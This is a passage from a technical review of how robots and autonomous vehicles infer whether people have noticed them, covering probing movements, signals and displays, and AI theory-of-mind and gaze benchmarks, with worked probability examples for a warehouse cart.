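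Three rules limit how far this can distort the plan. The robot considers only the plan's top few actions, rejects any that would take much longer than the plan's first choice, and follows the original plan until its estimate of the person's view is reasonably firm. The researchers rely on the original plan to exclude unsafe actions.

They first tested this in a kitchen game, where a simulated cook and a robot worked in separate areas and passed ingredients to each other. The cook's view was 30, 60, 90 or 360 degrees wide, and she remembered what she had seen for 40 time steps. Each game ended after 400 steps or three dishes. When the robot moved into the cook's view, the average number of dishes rose from 1.16 to 1.40, from 1.14 to 1.39 and from 0.69 to 1.06 for the three original plans tested. The relative gain was largest with the narrowest view, at over 60 per cent for each plan.

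Visibility may not explain all of the improvement. With the weakest of the three plans, steering the robot out of sight also raised deliveries when the view was 60 degrees or wider. With the 360-degree view, deliveries under that plan rose from 1.02 dishes when it was left unchanged to 1.45 when the robot tried to hide and 1.50 when it tried to be seen. Some of the gain probably came from disrupting a poor plan.

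In a simulated motorway, software that adjusted the acceleration of the cars around a driver worked better when it kept them out of the driver's view. With one of two types of traffic, this cut collisions from 4.03 to 2.62 per minute-long drive. With the other, it reduced collisions for drivers with views of 60 and 90 degrees but not 30 degrees, where drivers mostly hit cars they never saw. The researchers attribute the benefit to thinner traffic, which resulted from cars ahead speeding up to leave the driver's view, rather than to the cars being unseen.

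Twelve people then played both games. Masks on the screen limited half of them to a 30-degree view and the other half to a 60-degree view. In the kitchen, the original plan had done worst in simulation.

| Measure | Original plan | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking subtasks completed per person | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11.75 |
| Dishes delivered by all 12 people | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Collisions per drive | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
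| Distance driven per person | 1,779 m | 1,855 m | 1,733 m |

In the kitchen, people completed more than three times as many subtasks when the robot stayed in view, and 10 of the 12 ranked that robot best. The game's rules contributed to this. Players could choose to look for an item only after they had seen the robot carrying it, so seeing the robot gave them more moves to choose from as well as information.

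The differences in driving are small. Each person drove for one minute per condition, so the averages correspond to 15 collisions across all drivers with the original plan, 14 when cars stayed out of view and 17 when the software drew them into view. One or two clumsy drivers could produce a gap that small, and Fu and colleagues report no significance test. Seven of the 12 preferred the cars that stayed out of view, which they also rated as more helpful than the original traffic.

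The researchers assumed that a person's field of view stays the same width throughout an interaction, though attention narrows and shifts. A mask hides everything outside it, whereas a real person can turn their eyes or notice something at the edge of vision. The robot predicted people's actions from rules the researchers wrote by hand, and the simulated people followed similar rules, which made their behavior unusually easy to interpret. The results show what happens when a robot changes how visible it is, but the researchers don't report how close its estimates came to the true widths, so it is unclear how accurately it estimated what people could see.

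### Making a small move to see who reacts

Watching alone could not distinguish the assertive worker from the unaware one, because they behave alike until something changes. A machine can make a small, safe movement and check for a reaction, which researchers call probing. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues programmed a simulated self-driving car to probe other drivers by edging into their lane, braking slightly in front of them or inching into a junction. The researchers expected an attentive driver to slow down if timid or speed up if aggressive, and a distracted driver to continue at the same speed.

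After each move, the car updates the probability that the other driver is attentive. When choosing its next move, it favors a larger expected drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, alongside its usual goals, which include avoiding collisions. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the answer is certain.

A cart could use the same method at the corner. After one observation, it estimated a 0.45 probability that the worker had noticed it. Suppose it edges forward while it can still stop in time. Among workers who have noticed it, nine in ten of those who would wait react, and six in ten of those who would not wait glance over or speed up. One in ten unaware workers does something similar by chance. A reaction raises the estimate to 0.84, and no reaction lowers it to 0.26. On average, edging forward removes about 0.24 bits of uncertainty, compared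 with 0.01 bits for watching her take a few more steps.

Sadigh and colleagues tested their car with eight people in a driving simulator. Participants watched the road in some drives and played a game on a phone in others. For both attentive and distracted drivers, the car's estimates were more accurate when it probed than when it only watched. In simulations with idealised drivers, a car that only watched sometimes classified attentive drivers as distracted and distracted drivers as attentive. When the car judged that a driver was distracted, it backed off by returning to its lane, braking less or reversing out of the junction.

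The researchers modeled a distracted driver by taking a model of an attentive one and reducing the weight it gave to avoiding collisions. The model therefore treats a driver who has not noticed the car as one who cares less about hitting it. This is the same problem as confusing the unaware worker with the assertive one. It did little harm in this study, because the researchers had told each participant whether to pay attention, but on a real road the car could mistake a reckless driver for a distracted one.

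Probing is also most dangerous with the inattentive people it is meant to detect, because braking in front of a driver who is looking at a phone may cause the crash the car is trying to avoid. Sadigh and colleagues list safety as an open problem and did not test whether people would accept being probed. They also note that a probe can change the person, as when a cautious driver becomes aggressive after a car cuts in. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) raises a similar concern about vehicles that talk to their own drivers, because what the vehicle says affects the behaviour it uses to judge the driver's state.

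A probe can be useful even if it is what makes the person aware. If a worker notices the cart only because it lurched forward, her reaction still shows that she is aware of it now, which is what the cart is meant to detect. Frequent probing could make the method less useful, however. Workers who see carts edge forward and stop many times a day will probably learn to ignore the movement, and those who are aware of the cart but don't react will then seem unaware.

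### Later work on probing

Most later studies use probing to find out what people want or what they are like. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a human driver who wants to travel at 25 metres a second but is stuck behind a self-driving car. When the car only watched, it estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.86 metres a second, roughly its own speed, because the driver could not go faster. When it alternated between watching and probing, its estimate was 23.56.

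Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, extended probing to groups of tens of people to estimate their personalities from how they walk around a robot. In simulation, probing lowered the error by 29.2 per cent compared with only watching. The researchers made the robot's movements less aggressive because probing can make people uncomfortable even when nobody is in danger.

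A robot can probe people without disturbing them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot looks for situations in which people with different goals would have to act differently. If a cook may be making either porridge or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which both need, and leaves the cook to reach for the salt or the sugar. The researchers criticise earlier methods that pursue information without enough regard for the task, because the robot then takes many wrong actions. A cart could similarly time its approach so that aware and unaware workers would have to act differently while it still had room to stop.

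*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) comes closest to inferring awareness. In one of its simulated scenarios, a car estimates how distracted another driver is. In another, at a junction, the car estimates how cooperative a person is and whether that person is "oblivious", meaning that they act as if nobody else were there. Because these are separate unknowns, the car can represent both an assertive person and an unaware one, but it can only tell them apart if they behave differently. The car probes only as far as the information is likely to improve its own driving.

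In Hu and Fisac's tests, the collision rate stayed below 15 per cent for every design they tried, with 100 simulated runs each. That was better than the methods that did not probe, but far too high for a real road. The version they tested penalised collisions but did not rule them out. They suggest adding shielding, a separate safety system that takes over when a plan becomes dangerous. In Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), *SHARP*, the planner anticipates when the shield might take over, so that the car can still drive efficiently. A shield would let a cart edge forward to test a worker's reaction and would stop it in time if she walked on.

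Computing speed was another obstacle in 2022. Hu and Fisac's planner worked in time steps of 0.2 seconds but took about 0.48 seconds on average to compute each step with one person nearby, and about 4 seconds with three. A worker walking briskly at 1.5 metres a second covers about 6 metres in 4 seconds.

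## Signalling to people and checking that they saw it

A cart can get a reaction from a worker by edging forward. It can also beep, flash a light or speak, then wait for a response that only someone who had noticed it would give. It proceeds if the response comes, and otherwise signals again or stops.

Early schemes signalled to people without waiting for a response. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in 2013, describes a self-driving car that detects a pedestrian about to cross, decides how to respond, and announces its decision with a sign, lights or a speaker. The sequence in the patent's abstract ends with that announcement. Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs*, built a system that lets the pedestrian reply. The car sends its intention to the pedestrian's augmented-reality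 headset, which draws images over her view of the street. She answers by speaking or gesturing, and software interprets her answer and sends the request to the car by radio. The car decides whether the request is safe, and the headset shows whether the car accepted it.

Suppose a cart estimates a 0.30 probability that a worker has noticed it, and beeps. If the beep alerts half of the workers who had not noticed the cart, the estimate rises to 0.65 before anyone has responded. Suppose also that 70 per cent of those who now know about the cart look round within two seconds, and that 5 per cent of the rest happen to turn that way. If the worker looks, the estimate rises to 0.96. If the worker does not look, it falls to 0.37, which is still above 0.30 because some workers hear the beep and see no need to turn.

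The cart should not repeat this calculation unchanged for the next beep. If the calculation again assumes that half of the unaware workers will notice, the estimated probability that the worker has noticed the cart rises to 0.41 after a second ignored beep and 0.43 after a third. But a worker who missed the first beep may be deaf or wearing ear defenders, and will probably miss the others too. A second signal should use a different channel, such as a light on the floor ahead of her, and the cart should already be slowing.

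### Which responses count

A look back is the quickest response, but it is easy to misread. People turn towards a sound before they find its source, so a worker may look round, see a colleague's pallet truck and go back to her shelf without noticing the cart. Anyone else within earshot may turn too. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), pedestrians usually assume that a vehicle's signal is meant for them. If two workers are near the corner, one may nod at a beep intended for the other. A cart that attributes the nod to the wrong person makes a false-aware error.

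A change in the worker's path is useful because it may be what the cart needs, but she may have been about to turn into that aisle anyway. A step aside within a second of the beep is better evidence that she noticed it than one five seconds later. She may also have sped up because she mistook the signal for "go ahead".

Gestures are deliberate signals, but they can be ambiguous. Clérigo and colleagues asked 124 people, mostly Portuguese and in their early twenties, to rate nine gestures for communicating with a self-driving car. A raised palm for "stop" scored highest, at 5.87 out of 7, and a circling arm for "go around that" scored lowest, at 3.62. When the participants then matched gestures to spoken commands, 88.7 per cent chose the expected forward wave for "Car, go ahead", but four people chose the raised palm. One participant pointed out that a pedestrian might be thought to be the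 one told to go ahead. A hand raised to greet a colleague also looks much like one raised to stop a cart.

Speech can be more explicit, although traffic noise, accents and other people's conversations make it harder to recognise. Starting each command with the word "car" helps separate it from ordinary talk. The prototype sends nothing to the car if its confidence in a command's meaning is below 0.8. Clérigo and colleagues suggest that if a person's words and gesture conflict, the car should ignore the request or fall back to a safe state.

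A reply doesn't always mean that the worker will wait. Someone who says "Car, stop" has certainly noticed the cart and probably intends to walk in front of it.

People also expect machines to respond to them. In *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024), one participant stepped forward to show that she wanted to cross and asked why the car's signal had not changed back to green. Two other participants complained that there was "no negotiation". All three knew about the car, but they could not tell whether it had detected their intentions.

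### The dispute over eye contact

Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, argue that removing the driver creates a "social interaction void", because drivers and pedestrians use signals to settle who goes first. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) describes eye contact as how a person knows that someone else is paying attention to them. On this view, driverless vehicles need external displays (lights, text or sounds for people outside) to replace the driver's signals.

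AlAdawy and colleagues, who ran the windscreen experiments described earlier, think there was never much eye contact between pedestrians and drivers to lose. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, 66 per cent of participants said they tried to make eye contact with drivers when crossing, and 79 per cent believed pedestrians could see through a windscreen well enough to do so. They then looked at photographs of a car between 5 and 30 metres away in different kinds of light. In 71 per cent of answers, they could not tell whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and in 87 per cent they could not tell where the driver was looking. When they judged the driver's gaze, they were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Afterwards, only 53 per cent still believed eye contact was possible.

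A car travelling at 32 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, too short a gap for most people to start crossing. The researchers conclude that pedestrians decide from the car's movement before they can see its driver. But photographs on a computer screen probably show less than a person sees on the street, and the conclusion is weaker for slow vehicles at close range.

The experiments also tested only what a pedestrian can see of the driver. Drivers can often see that a pedestrian is looking at them even when the pedestrian can't see them. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment in which more drivers stopped when a pedestrian looked them in the eyes than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. A driverless car with a good camera can also use the pedestrian's gaze, with or without a display, so removing the driver takes away little of the vehicle's evidence about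 the pedestrian, though the pedestrian loses some evidence about the vehicle.

People do not always notice that a car has no driver. In staged encounters, researchers usually hide the driver under a costume shaped like a car seat. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) reports that people noticed the missing driver in only about 80 to 90 per cent of these encounters, even with conspicuous props. In one study it reviews, 79 per cent of participants correctly said that the car had no driver, but only 52 per cent recognised a driver who was there. Some of the people who reported an empty seat may therefore have failed to see anyone in it.

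In their own experiment, 37 cyclists each rode past a car four times, and in two of those passes the driver wore the costume. In interviews afterwards, 30 per cent mentioned the missing driver without prompting. On four more passes, the cyclists were asked whether there was a driver, and they were right 93 per cent of the time. The car was easy to see into because it moved at only about 10 kilometres an hour and stopped beside the cycle path. Most of the cyclists could see an empty seat when asked to look, and some may have noticed it earlier but not thought it worth mentioning.

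External displays can go unseen for the same reason. In *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers put a screen on a vehicle in a space shared with pedestrians. Ninety-two people looked at the screen, and 43 did not look at the vehicle. A display could not have informed those 43, though some of them may have heard the vehicle or seen it from the corner of an eye.

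*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications and found that researchers still disagree about whether displays are necessary. They agree that a vehicle's movement is the main source of information, and that a message should describe what the vehicle is doing instead of telling people what to do. Studies in virtual reality tend to clearly favour displays, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Participants in virtual reality usually know that a vehicle is coming, so these studies don't show whether people would notice a display on an ordinary day.

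Companies also signal in different ways. Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai, which run driverless cars in China, rely mainly on the car's movement, according to Tran and colleagues. Waymo, a robotaxi company in the United States, uses a dome of lights on the roof. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two of the dome's messages: shifting grey and white rectangles when the car is yielding, and a yellow figure when someone is crossing.

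### When to signal

A person who has noticed a machine but can't tell what it will do tends to keep looking at it. Liu, Hirayama and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians in Interactions*, asked ten people wearing eye trackers to walk through a space shared with a robotic wheelchair moving at up to 1 metre a second. In the first 20 trials a person rode and steered it. In the next 20 it was empty and seemed to drive itself, although an experimenter secretly stopped it by remote control. Participants found the empty wheelchair harder to understand, and the less they understood, the longer they looked. Six of the ten looked at it for significantly longer than at the occupied one, and one looked for less time. The order may have affected the results, because everybody met the occupied wheelchair first.

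The researchers recommend that a vehicle show its intention during an encounter, and show it more clearly if the person is still looking afterwards. A long look then means the person has noticed the machine but probably not understood it, so a cart should not treat the look as permission to go.

The group's later study with 13 people, *What Timing for an Automated Vehicle to Make Pedestrians Understand*, tried to find the best moment for a self-driving wheelchair to make its intention clear. Participants looked at the wheelchair for a median of 2.2 seconds in total in encounters they fully understood and 6.2 seconds in those they did not understand at all, though there were only about seven of the latter. The researchers recommend making the vehicle's intention clear after the person has looked at it for 0.5 seconds and before 6.5 seconds. The lower limit comes from the shortest looks that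 went with poor understanding. The upper limit is the point at which participants reported poor understanding in more than 40 per cent of encounters, the share expected from random answers on the five-point scale.

These limits show when confusion sets in, but the researchers did not test signals at different moments. The upper limit also suits only slow machines. In 6.5 seconds, the wheelchair covers 6.5 metres, while a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres.

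### Displays that adapt to the pedestrian

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, designed a display that stays off unless the car and the pedestrian seem to disagree about who goes first. The software estimates how soon each will reach the point where their paths cross, and compares these times with boundaries learned from 275 encounters filmed by drones. It converts each result into a number between 0 and 1, s_v for the vehicle and s_p for the pedestrian, and combines them:

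agreement = s_v × (1 − s_p) + s_p × (1 − s_v)

If the numbers are 0.95 and 0.05, one party is clearly going and the other clearly waiting, and agreement is about 0.91. If both are 0.9, agreement is 0.18. The display comes on when agreement is below 0.9 and both numbers are on the same side of 0.5, meaning that both parties intend to wait or both intend to go. The agreement condition is redundant, because agreement can't exceed 0.5 when both numbers are on the same side.

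Thirty-two people tested the display in virtual reality, along with a display that always came on within 25 metres and a car with no display. The table gives the averages for a car that yielded.

| Measure | No display | Fixed-distance display | Adaptive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first look to starting to cross | 6.90 s | 5.44 s | 4.79 s |
| Total time looking at the car | 5.79 s | 5.04 s | 4.18 s |
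| Self-rated attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.31 | 6.25 | 7.00 |

When the car did not yield, the adaptive display came on in only 17 of 32 trials. With the adaptive display, people stopped 2.17 seconds after first looking at the car, compared with 2.96 seconds with the fixed-distance display and 3.04 seconds with no display.

These times start when the pedestrian first looks at the car, so they show how quickly people decide once they have looked. The software infers a pedestrian's intention from her movement and does not separately estimate whether she has noticed the car. If she has not noticed it and walks steadily towards the road, the software will conclude that she intends to go first. If the car is yielding, their intentions appear to agree and the display stays off. If the car is not yielding, the display shows "DON'T WALK", but she isn't looking at it.

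### Warning someone who has not looked

A sound can reach a pedestrian who is looking elsewhere. *Design of a real-time computer-vision and gaze-based pedestrian warning system* (Thirunavukkarasu Kumaaravelu, 2022) describes a system that combines eye-tracking glasses with software that finds the nearest approaching vehicle in the glasses' video. If the wearer has looked at that vehicle for less than 300 milliseconds, a speaker on the wearer's belt sounds an alert. In a pilot on a busy road, the system alerted inattentive pedestrians with 67 per cent accuracy. It detected vehicles 93 per cent of the time but correctly identified the moving ones only 60 per cent of the time.

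The system treats a 300-millisecond look as proof that the pedestrian has seen the vehicle, although the children who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second. It also assumes that the pedestrian notices the vehicle once the alert sounds, so it doesn't check whether the warning worked. SaferCross, another application described in the thesis, does check, and it warns the driver if the pedestrian ignores the alert.

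### Robots in aisles and on pavements

A person can't see a light on a robot that is coming up behind her, so the robot has to use a sound or project something ahead of her. Approach direction therefore affects which signal to use as well as when to give it. The wheelchair in the two gaze studies crossed people's paths or met them head-on, and the researchers pooled those encounters, so the results don't show whether one direction calls for an earlier signal. The studies didn't test approaches from behind.

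According to Tran and colleagues, Coco's delivery robots use lights, flags and operating sounds to make people notice them, while Kiwibot and Serve Robotics have added features such as eyes, emojis and displays. Eyes may make a robot easier to understand, but only for people already looking at it.

A greeting has an advantage over a beep because people customarily answer it. If a humanoid robot says "good morning" and a worker answers, she has almost certainly heard it, though she may think a colleague spoke. If she also turns to face the robot, she is much less likely to have made that mistake. But people will probably stop reacting to frequent greetings, as with frequent probing. A humanoid can also turn its head towards someone, who may take this as eye contact even if the robot's cameras are elsewhere and have not detected her.

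Some people can't see or hear the signal. A deaf worker who saw the cart a minute ago will not react to its beep, and a cart that treats the lack of a reaction as unawareness makes a false-unaware error. A blind worker may hear the cart but never turn towards it, so a loop that accepts only a look as a response will never count him as aware. Vibration could reach both workers, but Tran and colleagues note that it would require people to carry a device. Waymo plays a melodic sound to help riders with low vision find their car, and *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) examines visual and auditory displays for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Using more than one kind of signal, and accepting more than one kind of response, would prevent some of these errors.

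### Trusting the display too much

A worker who sees a display that means "I have seen you" may reasonably assume that the machine will stop, though the display doesn't indicate whether it will. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) call it misuse when a pedestrian enters the road because she followed a display uncritically. They studied how trust in these displays develops by having 60 people make 50 simulated crossings each. Clérigo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that very legible or reassuring displays can lead pedestrians to rely on them without checking how the vehicle is moving.

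Sun and colleagues' results suggest another danger, that a display on one car can distract people from other cars. When the self-driving car did not yield, a human-driven car was also approaching in the opposite lane. The researchers measured how many seconds apart that car and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths crossed. Half of the gaps were between about 2 and 5 seconds without a display, between 1.4 and 3.8 seconds with the fixed-distance display, and between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds with the adaptive one. People also reported paying less attention to their surroundings with the fixed-distance display.

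There is also evidence against overtrust. In the shared-space experiment, whatever the screen showed, more of the people who looked at it crossed in front of the vehicle than stopped. A red screen or closed eyes, presumably meaning that the vehicle had not seen them, made no significant difference. These pedestrians did not simply obey the display, perhaps because they judged the vehicle by its movement or did not understand the images. But the vehicle was new to them, whereas warehouse workers would see the same light every day. If the light is nearly always right, they have good reason to stop checking the cart's speed.

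Overtrust would also weaken the cart's awareness estimate. If workers walk on as soon as the light appears at the edge of their view, they will look at the cart less, giving it fewer glances to use as evidence. A light meant for one worker may also reassure another whom the cart has not detected. As a precaution, the cart could turn the light on only after it has begun to brake for everyone near its path. A worker who trusts a light meant for someone else would then still have a slowing cart in front of her.

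## Tests of whether AI models can tell what someone knows

When a worker doesn't respond to a signal, a cart can still reason about what she could know. The planners described earlier do this with rules that engineers wrote for one setting. A general-purpose AI model, which answers questions about text and pictures, might be able to do it in any setting, and researchers have adapted tests from psychology to find out.

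Psychologists call the ability to work out what others see, know, believe and want theory of mind. The classic test is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child then has to say where Sally will look for it. Young children choose the box, because that is where the marble is. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), theory of mind develops between the ages of four and six.

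To answer correctly, a model must work out that Sally did not see Anne move the marble, that she therefore believes it is still in the basket, and that she will look there. For a cart, working out who perceived what matters most, because every later conclusion about what a worker knows depends on it.

Since 2023, researchers have given such tests to large language models. The strongest models now often pass short versions but score below people on harder ones, according to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026). In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories, such as making the container transparent, can also make a model fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports the objection that a model that has learned only from text has never looked through a transparent bag, so it may fail because it misunderstands bags and not because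 it can't represent beliefs. The reason for the failure matters less for a cart, because a model that doesn't realise people can see through wire shelving will misjudge what a worker has seen either way.

### A story with a hidden fact

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built *SimpleToM*, which tests separately whether a model can tell what someone is aware of and whether it can use that knowledge. They later added newer models, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published the work in 2026.

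Each story has two sentences. In one, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Language models drafted 3,600 stories about ten kinds of hidden fact, including flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked devices. The final set contains the 1,147 stories that all three human reviewers judged valid in every respect. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", which would give the answer away, so the model being tested has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can.

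The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 21 models tested. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
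| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Every model except the oldest nearly always recognised that the person was unaware, but these models were much worse at predicting what the person would do. GPT-5 scored 34 percentage points lower on the behaviour question than on the awareness question, so in at least 34 per cent of the stories it must have recognised that the person was unaware but wrongly predicted their behaviour. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls this the knowing-doing gap.

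When a model gets the behaviour question wrong, it always predicts what the person would do if she had the model's information, for example that Mary will report the mould. A cart making the same mistake would predict that a worker will wait for it when she has not seen it. The cart would then act as it would after a false-aware error, even though its model would correctly answer "no" if asked whether she had noticed the cart.

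In one test story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control instead of offering to help. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it gave the same answer. Its reasoning covered how dangerous the snake was but left out that the neighbour couldn't see it.

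### Closing the gap

Including a model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt when asking it to predict behaviour raised correct predictions from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A general instruction to think step by step helped those two models less and did not help Llama 3.1 405B. Software that uses a language model to predict a worker's movements should therefore probably ask first what she knows, then include the answer when asking what she will do.

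The reminder helped less with judging whether the act was reasonable. Claude's score rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2 and Llama 25.8. The wording of the question may explain part of this. Unknowingly buying mouldy crisps is a reasonable choice with a bad result, and a model could judge the result instead of the choice. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did. A cart does not need to judge whether a worker's behaviour is reasonable, so the behaviour scores are more relevant to it.

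Saxena, Janzen and Maaß ran SimpleToM again on three smaller models with freely available weights in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026). Llama 3.1 8B recognised the person's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, and adding brief retraining of a small part of the model on an answered question raised it to 69.7 per cent. They conclude that models can do better than their ordinary scores suggest, but leave open whether some of the ability is missing altogether.

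Gu and colleagues had reported different scores for the same model, with 88.1 per cent on awareness, 38.5 on behaviour and 54.6 on judgement. Saxena and colleagues measured only 26.2 on judgement, perhaps partly because they had the software pick whichever answer the model rated more probable, whereas Gu and colleagues had models write their answers. Because the judgement scores differed by 28 points between two runs of one test, a designer can learn little from small differences between models.

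SimpleToM also can't measure false-unaware errors, because the person in every story is unaware of the hidden fact. The right answers are always that they don't know, that they will act accordingly, and that doing so is reasonable, so a program that assumed nobody ever knows anything would score 100 per cent. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with one of their own experiments. They gave models answered examples from other kinds of story, and these may have taught the models which answer is usually right instead of how to reason.

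### The same gap in 2026 models

Saxena and colleagues did not test the strongest models, but a test with pictures shows a similar gap in models from 2026. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts a psychology experiment called the Director Task. The model sees three coloured blocks on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hides one block from the director but not from the model. If the director asks for the largest block and the hidden block is the largest, the director must mean the larger of the two blocks they can see.

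The researchers gave twelve such scenes to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models were right 71.3 per cent of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12.0 per cent of the time when asked which block to move. Nearly all of the correct answers to the second question came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which got all twelve scenes right, while seven models got none right. The models the researchers retested could pick the right block when the partition was removed, so they had understood the instruction and could see the blocks.

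Asking the models to say what the director could see before choosing a block helped again, and 59.3 per cent of their choices were correct. GPT-5.5 went from none right to ten of twelve, but the older GPT-5.4 still got none. The models could not reason before answering in the main test, and the researchers report that several models that had failed did better when allowed to reason. Twelve scenes is also a small sample.

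Adults make this mistake too. In a study that Zhang and colleagues cite, adults first reached for an object only they could see in 24 per cent of trials, and six-year-olds did so in 52 per cent.

### Removing what a person did not perceive

Another way to help a model is to remove from the story whatever the character did not perceive. SimToM (2024) does this with two prompts. The first tells the model to keep only the events the character knows about, and the second asks it to answer the question from what remains. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) describes a more explicit version called PercepToM. The model lists who perceived the event in each sentence, software keeps the sentences whose events the character perceived, and the model answers from those.

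In the earlier example, a worker is behind a rack when a cart leaves the loading dock. In a written version, the sentence about the cart leaving would describe the only event she did not perceive. Removing that sentence turns the question of where she thinks the cart is into simple reading comprehension, and the answer is the dock.

SimToM, a prompting method, produced modest gains in recent tests by Saxena and colleagues. It raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 40.5 to 45.6 per cent on OpenToM, a set of stories with several characters. Giving the same model answered examples about the same story raised its score to 60.4 per cent. SimToM was the best of the prompting methods in only one of the 12 combinations of model and test.

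Other work suggests that models often fail because they lose track of events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* describes software that translates a story into a formal planning language, so that a program can check where everything is after each event. With this software, GPT-4o scored close to humans on two benchmarks. A cart has much of this information, because it stores its route and can track people with its sensors. But tracking is not always enough. In a test about how mental states change over time, Saxena and colleagues gave three models a table of each character's mental states, and the best model still got only 42.2 per cent of the answers right.

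Filtering also removes information a cart needs, because a model that reads only the worker's version of events can't tell that she is wrong about where the cart is. *PICTURE* (2026) instead tells the model what a character doesn't know.

### Judging from a picture

In these stories, the model reads where everyone is, but a cart has to work that out from camera images. One skill it needs is gaze following, or finding what a person in a picture is looking at.

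The photographs in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* show one person at a table looking at one of two to four objects. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers when the person could turn his head naturally. The human scores come from a pilot study with photographs of about the same difficulty.

| Objects on the table | Guessing | GPT-5.2 | Specialised gaze software | People |
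|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 64 | 78 | 94 |
| 3 | 33 | 46 | 67 | 88 |
| 4 | 25 | 31 | 47 | 76 |

Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2. When the person kept his head still and moved only his eyes, its answers showed no sign of following the eyes. The specialised software also did much worse than people, although it had matched them on a standard set of internet photographs, where head direction is often enough to find the right answer. Training the software further on these photographs raised its accuracy from about 16 to 34 per cent when head and eyes pointed at different objects. The researchers therefore think the main problem is a lack of suitable training data.

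Models released in 2026 do better, though on easier pictures. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the predicted and true gaze directions within the picture. On a thousand pictures from the test set, the average error was 22.4 degrees for GPT-5.4 and 16.4 degrees for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 11.0 degrees for the best specialised model. One person who attempted the full test set also had an error of 11.0 degrees. *VL4Gaze* (2025), which used 124,000 images, likewise found that large general models struggle with gaze unless they are trained for it.

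Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if one person in a picture was looking at another's face. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed looks and false detections, GPT-5.4 scored 0.77, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.80 and the specialised model 0.85. The general models' scores are less impressive than they first appear. One person was looking at the other's face in half of the test pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.67.

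Neither task tests whether a model can tell that a worker is looking at the cart. In the cart's camera image, that worker is looking at a point outside the picture, which gaze following can't mark. In the other task, the person being looked at is always in the picture.

### Whether a person can see an object

A cart also needs to judge whether a worker can see it. For *Beyond Recognition* (2025), Góral, Ziarko and colleagues photographed toy figures beside small objects in 144 arrangements, with each figure facing towards or away from the object. They asked nine models whether the figure could see the object. Three people independently answered the same questions and agreed more than 99 per cent of the time.

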